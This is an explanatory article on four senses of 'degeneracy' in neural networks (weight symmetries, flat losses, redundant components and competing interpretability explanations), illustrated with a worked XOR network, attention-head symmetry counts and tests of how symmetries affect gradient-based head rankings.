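# Four kinds of degeneracy in neural networks: weight symmetries, flat losses, redundant components and competing explanations

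## Four uses of the word "degeneracy" for neural networks

Researchers use the word "degeneracy" for at least four many-to-one relations involving artificial neural networks. Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. Many settings close to those of a trained network can reach the same loss, the measure of error that training lowers. Several parts of one network can do the same job, and several incompatible explanations of one network can pass the same tests. Each relation takes different evidence to establish, but the literature uses "degeneracy" and related terms, such as "redundancy" and "non-identifiability", for all of them.

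### Weights, functions and losses

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. Most are weights, which multiply the values flowing through the network. The rest are biases, which add a constant. Researchers often call all of them "weights". In a feedforward network, values pass from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies the values it receives by its weights, sums the products, adds its bias and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

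A standard teaching example comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016). The task is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear function of the inputs computes it; the best linear fit outputs 0.5 everywhere. A network with two hidden units is enough. For inputs x and y:

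h1 = relu(x + y)

h2 = relu(x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x, y | h1 | h2 | Output | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network has nine adjustable numbers: four input weights, all equal to 1; two hidden biases, 0 and −1; two output weights, 1 and −2; and an output bias of 0.

The network's function is the whole map from inputs to outputs, including inputs that are not in the four-row table. At x = y = 0.75, for instance, the output is 1.5 − 2·0.5 = 0.5, although XOR is not defined there. The textbook's loss depends only on the outputs for the four binary inputs. It is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between those outputs and the correct answers. For this network it is zero, the lowest possible value.

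Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The final weights depend on the starting weights. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) ran gradient descent on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct two-neuron ReLU networks. These form two families, which solve the task with different functions.

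### Components, circuits and explanations

A component is a part of a network on which a researcher can intervene. In the XOR network, the natural components are the two hidden neurons. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, they are mostly attention heads and MLP layers. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers are small feedforward networks that work on each position separately. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as a graph of such components. Every component reads from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output to that sum. An edge leads from one component to another when the second can read the first one's output.

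In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero, its average or its value on another input, then measure how the network's behaviour changes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of replacement can change which parts of a network appear to carry a task. Researchers find a circuit by ablating many components or connections and keeping those whose ablation harms performance. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that reproduces its behaviour on a task to a stated standard, such as still answering a given share of test examples correctly while everything outside the subgraph is ablated. Bayat Makou and colleagues call their definition operational because the resulting circuit depends on how the researcher draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the result.

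A circuit shows where in the network a behaviour arises but not what the parts compute, and an explanation needs both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as an algorithm together with a mapping between groups of neurons and the algorithm's variables. The mapping assigns each pattern of activity in a group to one value of the corresponding variable. It is consistent if running a step of the network and then applying the mapping gives the same result as applying the mapping first and then running the corresponding step of the algorithm.

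One candidate algorithm for the XOR network is "OR, and not AND". In its mapping, h1 represents OR (0 is false, 1 and 2 are true) and h2 represents AND (0 is false, 1 is true). The translated values match those the algorithm would compute on all four inputs, so the mapping is consistent on those inputs.

An interchange intervention tests such an explanation more strictly. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with its value on a second input, and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction after the same swap. Suppose the XOR network runs on (1, 1), and the researcher replaces h1 = 2 with 1, its value on (0, 1). The output becomes 1 − 2·1 = −1. In the algorithm, the swap leaves both OR and AND true, so the prediction is "false". The network and the algorithm agree if only positive outputs count as true.

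### Four questions that separate the kinds

A reader can tell which kind of degeneracy a result concerns by asking what varies, what stays fixed, over which inputs it stays fixed, and whether it stays fixed exactly or approximately.

| Kind | What varies | What stays fixed | Over which inputs | Exactly or approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter symmetry | The weights, by a transformation available at every setting of them | The network's function | All possible inputs | Exactly |
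| Loss-landscape degeneracy | The weights, in the neighbourhood of a trained solution | The loss | The data on which the researcher computes the loss | Either: the loss stays level, or rises more slowly than quadratically |
| Functional redundancy | Which component does the job | The weights, and performance on a task | The task's inputs, with and without ablations | Approximately, to a chosen threshold |
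| Explanatory underdetermination | The explanation: its algorithm, its location in the network, or both | The network, the behaviour to explain and the standards of evidence | The inputs and interventions that the tests use | As strictly as the standards demand |

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) classify changes to the weights in a similar way in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. They sort symmetries by whether the change preserves the function or only the loss, and by whether it does so on all data, on a subset or on average over a distribution. Their strictest case, preserving the function on all data, is what the table calls parameter symmetry. Any change that preserves the function also preserves the loss, but a change can preserve the loss without preserving the function. They give the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on the inner products between its outputs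 for different inputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes every output but not the loss.

The same gap exists in ordinary training whenever a network has not reached the best possible loss. Two networks can make errors on different examples and still have the same average error, so a region of equal loss can contain many functions. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) address this in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* with a behavioural loss, which compares a network's outputs with those of a reference network instead of with the correct answers. Zero behavioural loss means the two networks' outputs are identical on every training example, but they may differ on other inputs. Calling a solution "flat" is therefore incomplete without specifying which loss is meant.

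Functional redundancy concerns how a single network with fixed weights divides its work, and researchers can reveal it by intervening on components. Chen and colleagues cite an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which certain attention heads stay largely inactive until a researcher ablates the heads that normally do a particular job, and then take over that job.

Explanatory underdetermination does not require spare capacity in the network, because it concerns differences between researchers' explanations of the network. Méloux and colleagues consider two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An explanation of how a network handles grammar does not compete with an explanation of how it does arithmetic, because their goals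 differ.

The XOR network gives a different answer for each kind.

The network has *parameter symmetry*. If the weights into h1 double and its output weight halves, its contribution becomes relu(2x + 2y)/2, which equals relu(x + y) for every x and y.

The network also has *loss-landscape degeneracy* beyond its symmetries. Replacing h2 with relu(2x + 2y − 3) keeps the loss at zero, because the new unit still gives 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the four binary inputs, but it raises the network's output at x = y = 0.75 from 0.5 to 1.5. The weights can also change gradually from the old solution to the new one. The unit relu(s(x + y) − (2s − 1)) fits the four inputs for every s from 1 to 2, so increasing s from 1 to 2 changes the function continuously while the loss stays at zero.

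The hidden units have no *functional redundancy*, because neither makes up for the loss of the other. Setting h2 to zero gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows of the table, and setting h1 to zero gives 0, 0, 0 and −2.

*Explanatory underdetermination* depends on which tests count. In a rival explanation to "OR, and not AND", h1 already carries XOR, with 1 as true and both 0 and 2 as false, and the output copies it. The two explanations are equally consistent on the four inputs. The interchange intervention above distinguishes them. After the swap, h1 equals 1, so the rival explanation predicts "true", but the network's output is −1.

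### Degenerate models in statistics

Some of the confusion is older than interpretability research, since statisticians and biologists had each given "degeneracy" a technical sense of their own. In statistics the adjective belongs to a matrix. A statistical model with weights w assigns a probability p to each output for a given input. Its Fisher information matrix records how sensitively these probabilities respond to small changes in the weights:

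I(w) = E[ ∇ log p · (∇ log p)ᵀ ]

Here ∇ is the vector of derivatives with respect to the weights, and E is the average over the data. For any direction v in the space of weights, vᵀI(w)v is the average of (v·∇ log p)². This average is zero only if a small step along v changes no output's probability to first order. If it is zero for some direction, the matrix I(w) is degenerate, or singular. *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026) calls such a model locally flat, meaning that tiny changes in the parameter produce no detectable change in the distribution.

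Adding normally distributed noise with variance 1 to the XOR network's output f turns the network into a statistical model, and its Fisher matrix I(w) equals the average of ∇f(∇f)ᵀ over the inputs. Each input contributes a matrix of rank at most one, so four inputs give a rank of at most four. With nine weights, that leaves at least five degenerate directions. If the inputs instead spread over the whole plane, the rank rises to seven. The two remaining degenerate directions are the rescalings of h1 and h2, which are parameter symmetries and exist whatever the data. The other three came from having only four data points. A degenerate Fisher matrix can thus reflect parameter symmetry, flatness on particular data, or both.

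A statistical model is identifiable if different parameters always give different probability distributions, so that unlimited data would fix the parameter uniquely. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls a model regular if it is identifiable and has a positive-definite (that is, non-degenerate) Fisher matrix, and singular otherwise. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) has essentially the same definition. A model can therefore be singular because it is not identifiable, because its Fisher matrix is degenerate, or both. *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I* (2017) uses "singular" only for points where the matrix is degenerate, and calls points "unidentifiable" if they share their distribution with another parameter.

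Two one-parameter models show that neither condition implies the other. The first is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean w². The parameters 1 and −1 give the same distribution, so the model is not identifiable, but the Fisher information at w = 1 is 4, not zero. The second has the same variance but mean w³. Every w gives a different distribution, so the model is identifiable, but the Fisher information, 9w⁴, is zero at w = 0.

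Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so the weights are not identifiable. For feedforward ReLU networks, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* states that the Fisher matrix is degenerate at all nontrivial weight vectors. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. It studies the set of low-loss weights around a solution and summarises the set's size in a number called the learning coefficient. *Dead Directions* (2026) uses "degenerate" in this tradition, to describe the local geometry at a trained solution.

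Even when weights are non-identifiable, some weight settings give different functions, so data can determine the class of settings that share one function, though never a single member of it. The notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) calls this "partial identification", a term from statistics.

Méloux and colleagues apply the statistical term "identifiable" to explanations, explicitly by analogy. In their sense, a method of interpretation is identifiable if only one explanation meets fixed standards of validity. The unknown is an algorithm with its mapping onto the network, and the evidence includes interventions inside the network, whereas a statistician would have only its outputs. Recent papers use the term in both senses. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) calls the structure of networks non-identifiable because structurally distinct networks can implement the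 same input-output mapping. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same term to "interpretability queries", the questions researchers ask about a network, when many incompatible explanations fit one phenomenon.

### Degeneracy and redundancy in biology

Biologists use "degeneracy" to describe the parts of a system. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They name the genetic code and the immune system as well-known cases. In the genetic code, several triplets of bases specify the same amino acid.

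Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, describes redundant components as identical components with identical functions, such as the many pacemaker cells that generate one heartbeat, whereas degenerate components differ from one another and overlap only partially in what they can do. In engineered systems and organisms, spare copies help when one of them fails or when demand rises, but they protect only against a very specific type of disturbance.

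Interpretability researchers rarely follow this usage. In the biologists' sense, a network with two copies of the same neuron is redundant, and one with two differently built attention heads that can each produce the same answer is degenerate. Functional redundancy, as used in the table of four kinds, covers both. Ablation alone cannot distinguish them, because it shows that performance holds up without a component but not how closely the substitute resembles it.

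Researchers also apply the biological sense of "degeneracy" to weights and circuits. Theiss and colleagues write that artificial networks, "like biological neural networks, are degenerate", meaning that many settings of the weights, and hence many patterns of neural activity, can support the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Edelman and Gally for "a form of circuit degeneracy analogous to degeneracy in biological systems". They study a search procedure that returns structurally different subgraphs of one trained network, all of which perform the same function. They distinguish this circuit degeneracy from compensation by other components after an ablation and from non-uniqueness of the weights.

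Other papers use the word in two senses within a sentence or a few pages. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) introduce degeneracy by writing that "many different parameters implement the same function or achieve the same loss", which combines two rows of the table. Bushnaq and colleagues first call networks degenerate because many choices of parameters implement the same function. In their next section, they call a parameterisation degenerate when many choices achieve the same loss, and they then introduce the behavioural loss to deal with the difference.

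In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) use "functional redundancy" to mean that "many parameter directions can be perturbed or removed with little effect" on the network's function. They argue that exact symmetry is too narrow a definition for understanding task performance, since a direction may have a very small but nonzero effect. They measure how far a network's outputs on a reference set of inputs shift when its weights move, so the result belongs under loss-landscape degeneracy, with the behavioural loss as the loss. This case is the easiest to misread, because the term suggests an experiment on interchangeable neurons or attention heads.

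## Undoing permutations, rescalings and other exact symmetries of the weights

Parameter symmetry is the only one of the four kinds of degeneracy that a researcher can establish by algebra alone. Because of it, two networks with different weights can compute the same function.

### Swapping, flipping and rescaling neurons

Take a hidden layer with input weights W₁, biases b₁, output weights W₂ and an activation function σ, which acts on each neuron separately. The layer contributes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) to the output. Suppose that an invertible matrix g passes through the activation, meaning that σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z) for every z, where ρ(g) is also an invertible matrix. Multiplying W₁ and b₁ by g then multiplies the hidden values by ρ(g), and a matching change to W₂ cancels this:

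W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ σ(gW₁x + gb₁) = W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ρ(g) σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁)

Zhao and colleagues derive the standard symmetries of neurons from this rule. The activation function determines which matrices pass through.

If the activation treats all neurons in a layer alike, reordering the neurons only reorders their outputs. Reordering the output weights in the same way then leaves the weighted sum unchanged. A layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orderings, so the XOR network, with two hidden neurons, has two.

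Networks with odd activations such as tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), have a sign-flip symmetry. Negating a neuron's input weights and bias negates its output, and also negating its output weights cancels the change. Zhao and colleagues trace this symmetry to a 1993 paper by Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen. ReLU networks lack it because relu(−z) does not equal −relu(z).

Positive rescalings pass through ReLU, because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) whenever c is positive. They are continuous, so every ReLU neuron has a whole curve of equivalent settings. In the XOR network, multiplying the input weights and bias of h2 by 3 and dividing its output weight by 3 gives:

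h2′ = relu(3x + 3y − 3)

output = h1 − (2/3)·h2′

On the four binary inputs, h2′ is 0, 0, 0 and 3, so the outputs are still 0, 1, 1 and 0. The functions also agree on other inputs. For example, at x = y = 0.75, h2′ is 1.5 and the output is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, as before.

Some common activations allow only permutations, including GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses in its MLP layers, as Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. Other parts of a network have symmetries that need no compensating change. Batch normalisation divides each neuron's input by its spread over a batch of examples, so multiplying the incoming weights by a positive constant has no effect. A final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to the weights behind every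 score has no effect.

The possible rescalings also depend on how the network is wired. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) works through convolutional and residual networks. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position in an image, so only a whole channel can change scale. A residual block adds its input to its output, so the two must share any rescaling, and only the channels inside the block can change scale independently. If a network has S parameters and H neurons or channels that can change scale independently, removing the rescalings leaves S − H directions. For the XOR network this is 9 − 2 = 7, which is the rank of its Fisher matrix when the inputs cover the whole plane.

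### Two matrix freedoms in every attention head

An attention head multiplies the vector x at each position in the text by three matrices to produce a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V. Each has d numbers, where d is the head size. The score between positions m and n is the inner product of a query and a key:

score = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ = x_m (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_nᵀ

A softmax turns the scores into proportions. The head uses these proportions to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the product to the residual stream.

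The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible d × d matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_Q U and W_K with W_K(U⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. Similarly, the head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through W_V W_O, which stays the same if W_V is replaced with W_V T and W_O with T⁻¹W_O for any invertible d × d matrix T. U and T each have d² free entries, so each head has 2d² directions in which its weights can change without affecting its output. Swapping heads within a layer also leaves the layer's output unchanged, because the layer sums their outputs.

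GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, each of size 64. Each head's weights can move in 2·64² = 8,192 directions without changing the function, which gives 1,179,648 directions in all. The four matrices of all 144 heads contain about 28.3 million weights, so these directions make up 1/24 of the total. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, derives the general fraction, 1/(2H) for H heads per layer. In a single head as wide as the model, half the query and key weights would be redundant. Morrow suggests that reducing this redundancy may explain part of the benefit of multiple heads, which researchers usually attribute to heads attending to different things.

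Biases add a few more directions of symmetry. A bias on the keys, for example, adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query, which doesn't change the softmax output.

How a model encodes position can remove most of the query-key freedom. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) compare two encodings in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector to the input at each position, which does not touch the matrices inside the head, so the symmetries survive. The same reasoning covers GPT-2, which adds learned position vectors. Rotary encoding, common in recent language models, instead rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position. A rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions now stands between W_Q and W_Kᵀ:

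score = x_m W_Q R_(m−n) W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

U and its inverse cancel only if U commutes with R at every distance. R splits the d coordinates into d/2 pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. A matrix commutes with all these rotations exactly when it rotates and stretches each pair separately. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives this by treating each pair as one complex number, which U can multiply by any nonzero complex number. That leaves one angle and one stretch per pair, or d directions instead of d². If two pairs rotate at the same speed, more matrices commute and the freedom is larger. The value-output freedom stays at d² because the rotations aren't applied to the values.

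Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Every query head in the group must compensate for a change to the shared key, so all of them need the same U. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves that this reduces the number of independent query-key rotations from one per head to one per group, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) gives the corresponding count for the value-output side. The table applies these restrictions to a model of GPT-2 small's shape, with three query heads per group in the grouped-query versions.

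| Type of attention | Query-key directions | Value-output directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in GPT-2 | 589,824 | 589,824 | 1,179,648 |
| Rotary encoding | 9,216 | 589,824 | 599,040 |
| Shared keys and values | 196,608 | 196,608 | 393,216 |
| Rotary encoding, shared keys and values | 3,072 | 196,608 | 199,680 |

Published counts are sometimes lower because a paper considers only some of the matrices. *GaugeQuant* allows rotations but not stretches, which leaves 32 of the 64 query-key directions in a rotary head of size 64. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) applies one shared rotation to queries and keys in ordinary attention, which leaves 2,016 of the full 4,096 directions at head size 64.

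### When these are the only symmetries

If the list of known symmetries is incomplete, a researcher can undo every symmetry on it and still find different weights in two networks that compute the same function. Completeness theorems rule this out for certain architectures, usually for "generic" weights, meaning all weights outside a set of zero volume.

In 1992, Sussmann proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and neither has a superfluous neuron, their weights agree up to permutations and sign flips. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, others later proved similar results for several other smooth activations.

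ReLU is harder, but the XOR network is simple enough to work out by hand. Its function bends along exactly two lines, x + y = 0 and x + y = 1, so a two-neuron network with the same function needs one neuron for each line. The sharpness of each bend then determines the neuron, except for its scaling and the side of the line on which it is active. Since relu(z) = z + relu(−z), switching the active side changes the function by a linear term, which is x + y for h1 and −2(x + y − 1) for h2. The output bias cannot cancel the change, because neither these terms nor their sum is constant. The nine numbers are therefore unique up to swapping and rescaling.

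A small change to the output weights breaks this argument. With s = x + y, the function relu(s) − relu(s − 1) equals 1 + relu(−s) − relu(1 − s). Both are two-neuron ReLU networks, but no permutation or positive rescaling turns one into the other. The linear terms, s and 1 − s, add up to a constant, which happens only when the output weights cancel exactly. Petzka and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have extra equivalents only in degenerate cases. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two neurons that bend along the same line.

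Results for deeper ReLU networks are more limited. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that permutations and rescalings are the only symmetries for a set of weights with positive volume, either when the layers never widen or when every layer is wider than the input. That set can still be a small share of all possible weights. In experiments by Grigsby and colleagues (2023), the chance that a network had no hidden symmetries rose with width and fell with depth.

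Deng and colleagues prove a different kind of completeness. They consider rules that map each setting of the weights to one that computes the same function, and that vary smoothly in a technical sense (quasianalytic). For ReLU networks with at least two neurons or channels in every hidden layer, every such rule combines a fixed permutation with positive rescalings. A particular network may still have other equivalent weight settings, for instance when it contains an unused neuron.

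Tran and colleagues state a theorem about single attention layers in which every query, key, value and output matrix has full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and their weights differ only by a permutation of the heads and the two matrix freedoms. Tran and colleagues also prove a counterpart for rotary encoding, which has the smaller query-key freedom. Random weights meet both conditions with probability one, but training does not pick weights at random, so the ranks of a trained model's matrices are worth computing.

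No theorem identifies all the exact symmetries of a whole language model. Shahverdi and colleagues list deep softmax attention as an open problem, even without MLP layers, skip connections or normalisation. They also note that ReLU and GELU satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so a pair of neurons can pass a value through the activation unchanged. The figure of 1,179,648 function-preserving directions for GPT-2 small therefore includes only those from known symmetries, and the true number may be higher.

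### Three ways to remove a symmetry

One way is to work only with quantities that no symmetry changes. For a ReLU neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weight a, these include the products aw and ab, which together with the sign of a determine what the neuron contributes. For h2, the products are (−2, −2) and 2, both before and after the rescaling by 3. For an attention head, the invariants are W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. With rotary encoding, two heads can have the same W_Q W_Kᵀ but compute different scores, so the full invariant is W_Q R W_Kᵀ at every distance, where R is the rotation for that distance.

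A second option is to convert each network to a standard form. For ReLU neurons, a researcher can rescale each neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm, then sort the neurons by some fixed rule. The incoming weights and bias of h2 have norm √3 ≈ 1.73, and its output weight has size 2. The rescaling by 3 changes these to about 5.20 and 0.67. Balancing either version makes both sizes about 1.86, so the two versions become identical. For attention without rotary encoding, balancing W_Q against W_K fixes only one of the 4,096 query-key directions. A singular value decomposition of the two matrices' product fixes the rest, apart from signs, when the singular values all differ.

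Without this step, properties of the representation can be mistaken for properties of the function. In the XOR network, the second derivative of the loss with respect to h2's output weight is 0.5. After the rescaling by 3 it is 4.5, so the loss is nine times as sharply curved in that direction even though the function is the same. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) therefore measures curvature on a space in which each orbit is a single point. The construction requires weights with no vanishing or collinear neurons. The learning coefficient does not need this correction because rescaling does not change it.

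To compare two separately trained networks, researchers usually align them first, applying the symmetry that brings one as close as possible to the other. The XOR network shows why. Suppose we swap its two neurons and average the result with the original, weight by weight. Both neurons in the average are relu(x + y − 0.5) with output weight −0.5, and the outputs for the four inputs are 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The mean squared error is about 1.69, although the two networks we averaged compute the same function with zero error. If we undo the swap before averaging, the average is the original network.

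The loss barrier between two networks is a standard measure based on this excess loss. It is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between their weights exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues aligned networks by weight matching, which searches for the permutation of neurons that makes the two sets of weights most similar.

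Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) extended the method to transformers in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They match MLP neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights, and attention heads by the distance between their query-key and value-output products. They also rotate the residual stream. This leaves the function unchanged if they first fold the learned constants of the normalisation layers into neighbouring weights, then adjust every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. In a further step called learned matching, they use gradient descent to adjust the permutations and the rotation to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint of the line.

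They trained small vision transformers on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two six-layer models of the GPT-2 type on a collection of books. These are the barriers they measured:

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
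| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Much of the apparent distance between the trained models therefore came from differences in how they were represented. Learned matching barely changed the permutations found by weight matching, and improved on it mainly by slightly adjusting the rotation. Tran and colleagues object that the method overlooks the ways the matrices inside an attention head can change without affecting its output. The method compares heads using matrix products that stay the same under these changes, but it does not search over the changes.

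Two networks with a barrier of zero between them can still compute different functions, because they can have the same loss while making different errors. A high barrier is also only weak evidence that the functions differ, because finding the best permutations is computationally hard and the search may have missed them.

### Testing a reported quantity with a random symmetry

Suppose a paper reports that certain neurons have the largest weights, or that certain heads have the largest gradients. A simple test shows whether such a result depends on the representation:

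1. Apply a randomly chosen parameter symmetry to the trained network.
2. Check that the outputs are the same up to rounding error.
3. Recompute the quantity, keeping track of any neurons or heads that changed places.
4. Compare the two values, and any ranking or decision based on them.

In the XOR network, rescaling h2 by 3 can reverse which neuron ranks as more important. At the input (1, 1), the gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's output weight equals the neuron's value, which is 2 for h1 and 1 for h2, so h1 matters more by this measure. After the rescaling, the values are 2 and 3, so h2 matters more, although the network still computes the same function.

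Ablation passes the test because setting h2 to zero gives the same outputs before and after the rescaling. If the symmetry also swaps the neurons, the researcher must ablate the neuron that now has h2's role. Replacing h2 with its average, or with its value on another input, also passes, because the replacement value is rescaled along with the neuron. Replacing it with a fixed number such as 1 fails, because its contribution to the output would be −2 in one version and −2/3 in the other.

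The result of the test also depends on which component is ablated. Ablating a whole attention head passes because every symmetry maps heads to heads. Ablating one of the 64 coordinates of a head's value vector generally fails, because an invertible matrix can mix that coordinate with the other 63.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, ran this kind of test on gradients in trained transformers. Engineers use gradient size to decide which heads to prune, or remove to make a model smaller. Kim multiplied each head's query matrix by a positive number c and divided its key matrix by c, or did the same with the value and output matrices. This divides the gradient of the multiplied matrix by c and multiplies the gradient of the other by c. The rescaling is also an exact symmetry under rotary encoding, and under grouped-query attention if all heads in a group use the same c.

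The main experiment covered 66 combinations of model, layer and matrix pair, using classifiers trained on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE. The rescaling changed none of the predicted labels. Kim then compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after rescaling. The median overlap was one head in three, and some cases had no overlap. Two random choices of three heads from a layer of twelve would share 0.75 heads on average, so the ranking typically retained little information. The top three heads stayed the same in all 66 cases when Kim ranked them by the effect of ablating the head, by the norm of the weights multiplied by the norm of their gradient, or by the gradient after balancing the paired matrices.

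Different rankings lead to different pruned models. In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients (22 heads) from the original and rescaled versions of an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The two selections differed in four heads. After pruning, the original model's accuracy was 50.92%, close to chance, while the rescaled model's was 94.84%. There is therefore no reason to assume that the weights training happens to produce give the right ranking.

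Kim also proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads. If A and B are the sizes of the gradients for a head's two matrices, the combined gradient after rescaling by a factor c has size √(A²c² + B²/c²), which grows without limit as c grows. Choosing a large enough c for each head in turn therefore puts the heads in any order. The proof requires only that both gradients are nonzero and that the heads can be rescaled independently.

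How much this matters for ordinary models depends on how uneven their scales are. In eight public models, balancing the paired matrices required factors between 0.837 and 1.077, a milder imbalance than the experiments introduced. But mild rescalings can still have an effect. In 324 tests on DistilBERT, a small language model, the average overlap was 0.787 under Kim's mild rescalings and 0.512 under the aggressive ones. With mild rescalings of the value and output matrices, the accuracy of the pruned models differed by 17.89 percentage points on one GLUE task, but by less than one point on another.

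A measure that passes this test may still be a poor one. Balancing made the two versions of each model agree on which heads to remove, but Kim notes that removing them could still harm accuracy. The test also covers only the symmetries that the researcher applies. Kim's balanced gradients stay the same when each head is rescaled by a single number, but that is only one direction out of thousands, and a general invertible matrix could still change them. For that case, Kim derives a gradient score for the product of two matrices. This score stays the same under any invertible change of the factors that preserves their product.

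A quantity that changes under these symmetries can still be informative about training. Gradient descent acts on the weights themselves, so two networks that compute the same function can learn differently from the same data. The gradient with respect to a weight correctly describes how the next training step will change that weight, even though it is not a property of the function.

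## Extra freedom in the weights when neurons are duplicated or unused

Any setting of a ReLU network's weights can be permuted and rescaled without changing the network's function, but some settings have further equivalents. Most of these settings belong to reducible networks, meaning that a narrower network of the same type could compute the same function. The two-neuron XOR network is not reducible, because its function bends along two lines and each neuron produces a bend along only one. Adding a third neuron that leaves the function unchanged makes the network reducible and gives it equivalents that permutations and rescalings cannot produce.

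### Unused, duplicate and cancelling neurons

Let the third neuron be h3 = relu(px + qy + r), with output weight a. If a is zero, h3 has no effect on the output, so p, q and r can take any values. If p and q are zero instead, h3 always equals relu(r), and the output bias can offset its contribution for any a and r.

A duplicate creates a different kind of freedom. Suppose h3 is a copy of h2, so that both equal relu(x + y − 1), and the two copies share h2's output weight of −2:

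output = h1 − 2t·h2 − 2(1 − t)·h3

The last two terms add up to −2·h2 for every t, so the function is the same on the whole plane. The copies can have output weights of −1 and −1 (t = 0.5), −0.5 and −1.5 (t = 0.25), or −6 and 4 (t = 3). This continuous family exists only because of the duplicate. Rescaling cannot change t, because it preserves the product of a neuron's input and output weights, and these products depend on t.

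The larger network has 13 adjustable numbers. Rescaling its three neurons gives three free directions, meaning directions in which the weights can change without changing the function, and changing t adds a fourth. At t = 1 the output weight of h3 is zero, so h3 is unused as well as a duplicate, and its input weights and bias can take any values without changing the function. Once these differ from h2's, the network has five free directions: the three input numbers of h3 and the rescalings of h1 and h2. Weight settings that compute the same function can therefore have different numbers of free directions.

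When inputs are spread over the whole plane and t is between 0 and 1, the Fisher matrix has six degenerate directions, but only four of them preserve the function exactly. In the other two, the copies' input weights move in opposite directions and their effects cancel only to first order.

Duplicates also make ablation results depend on the choice of weights. Setting the first copy to zero changes the output at (1, 1) from 0 to 2t, so the measured effect is 0 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1. Setting both copies to zero changes the output to 2 for every t.

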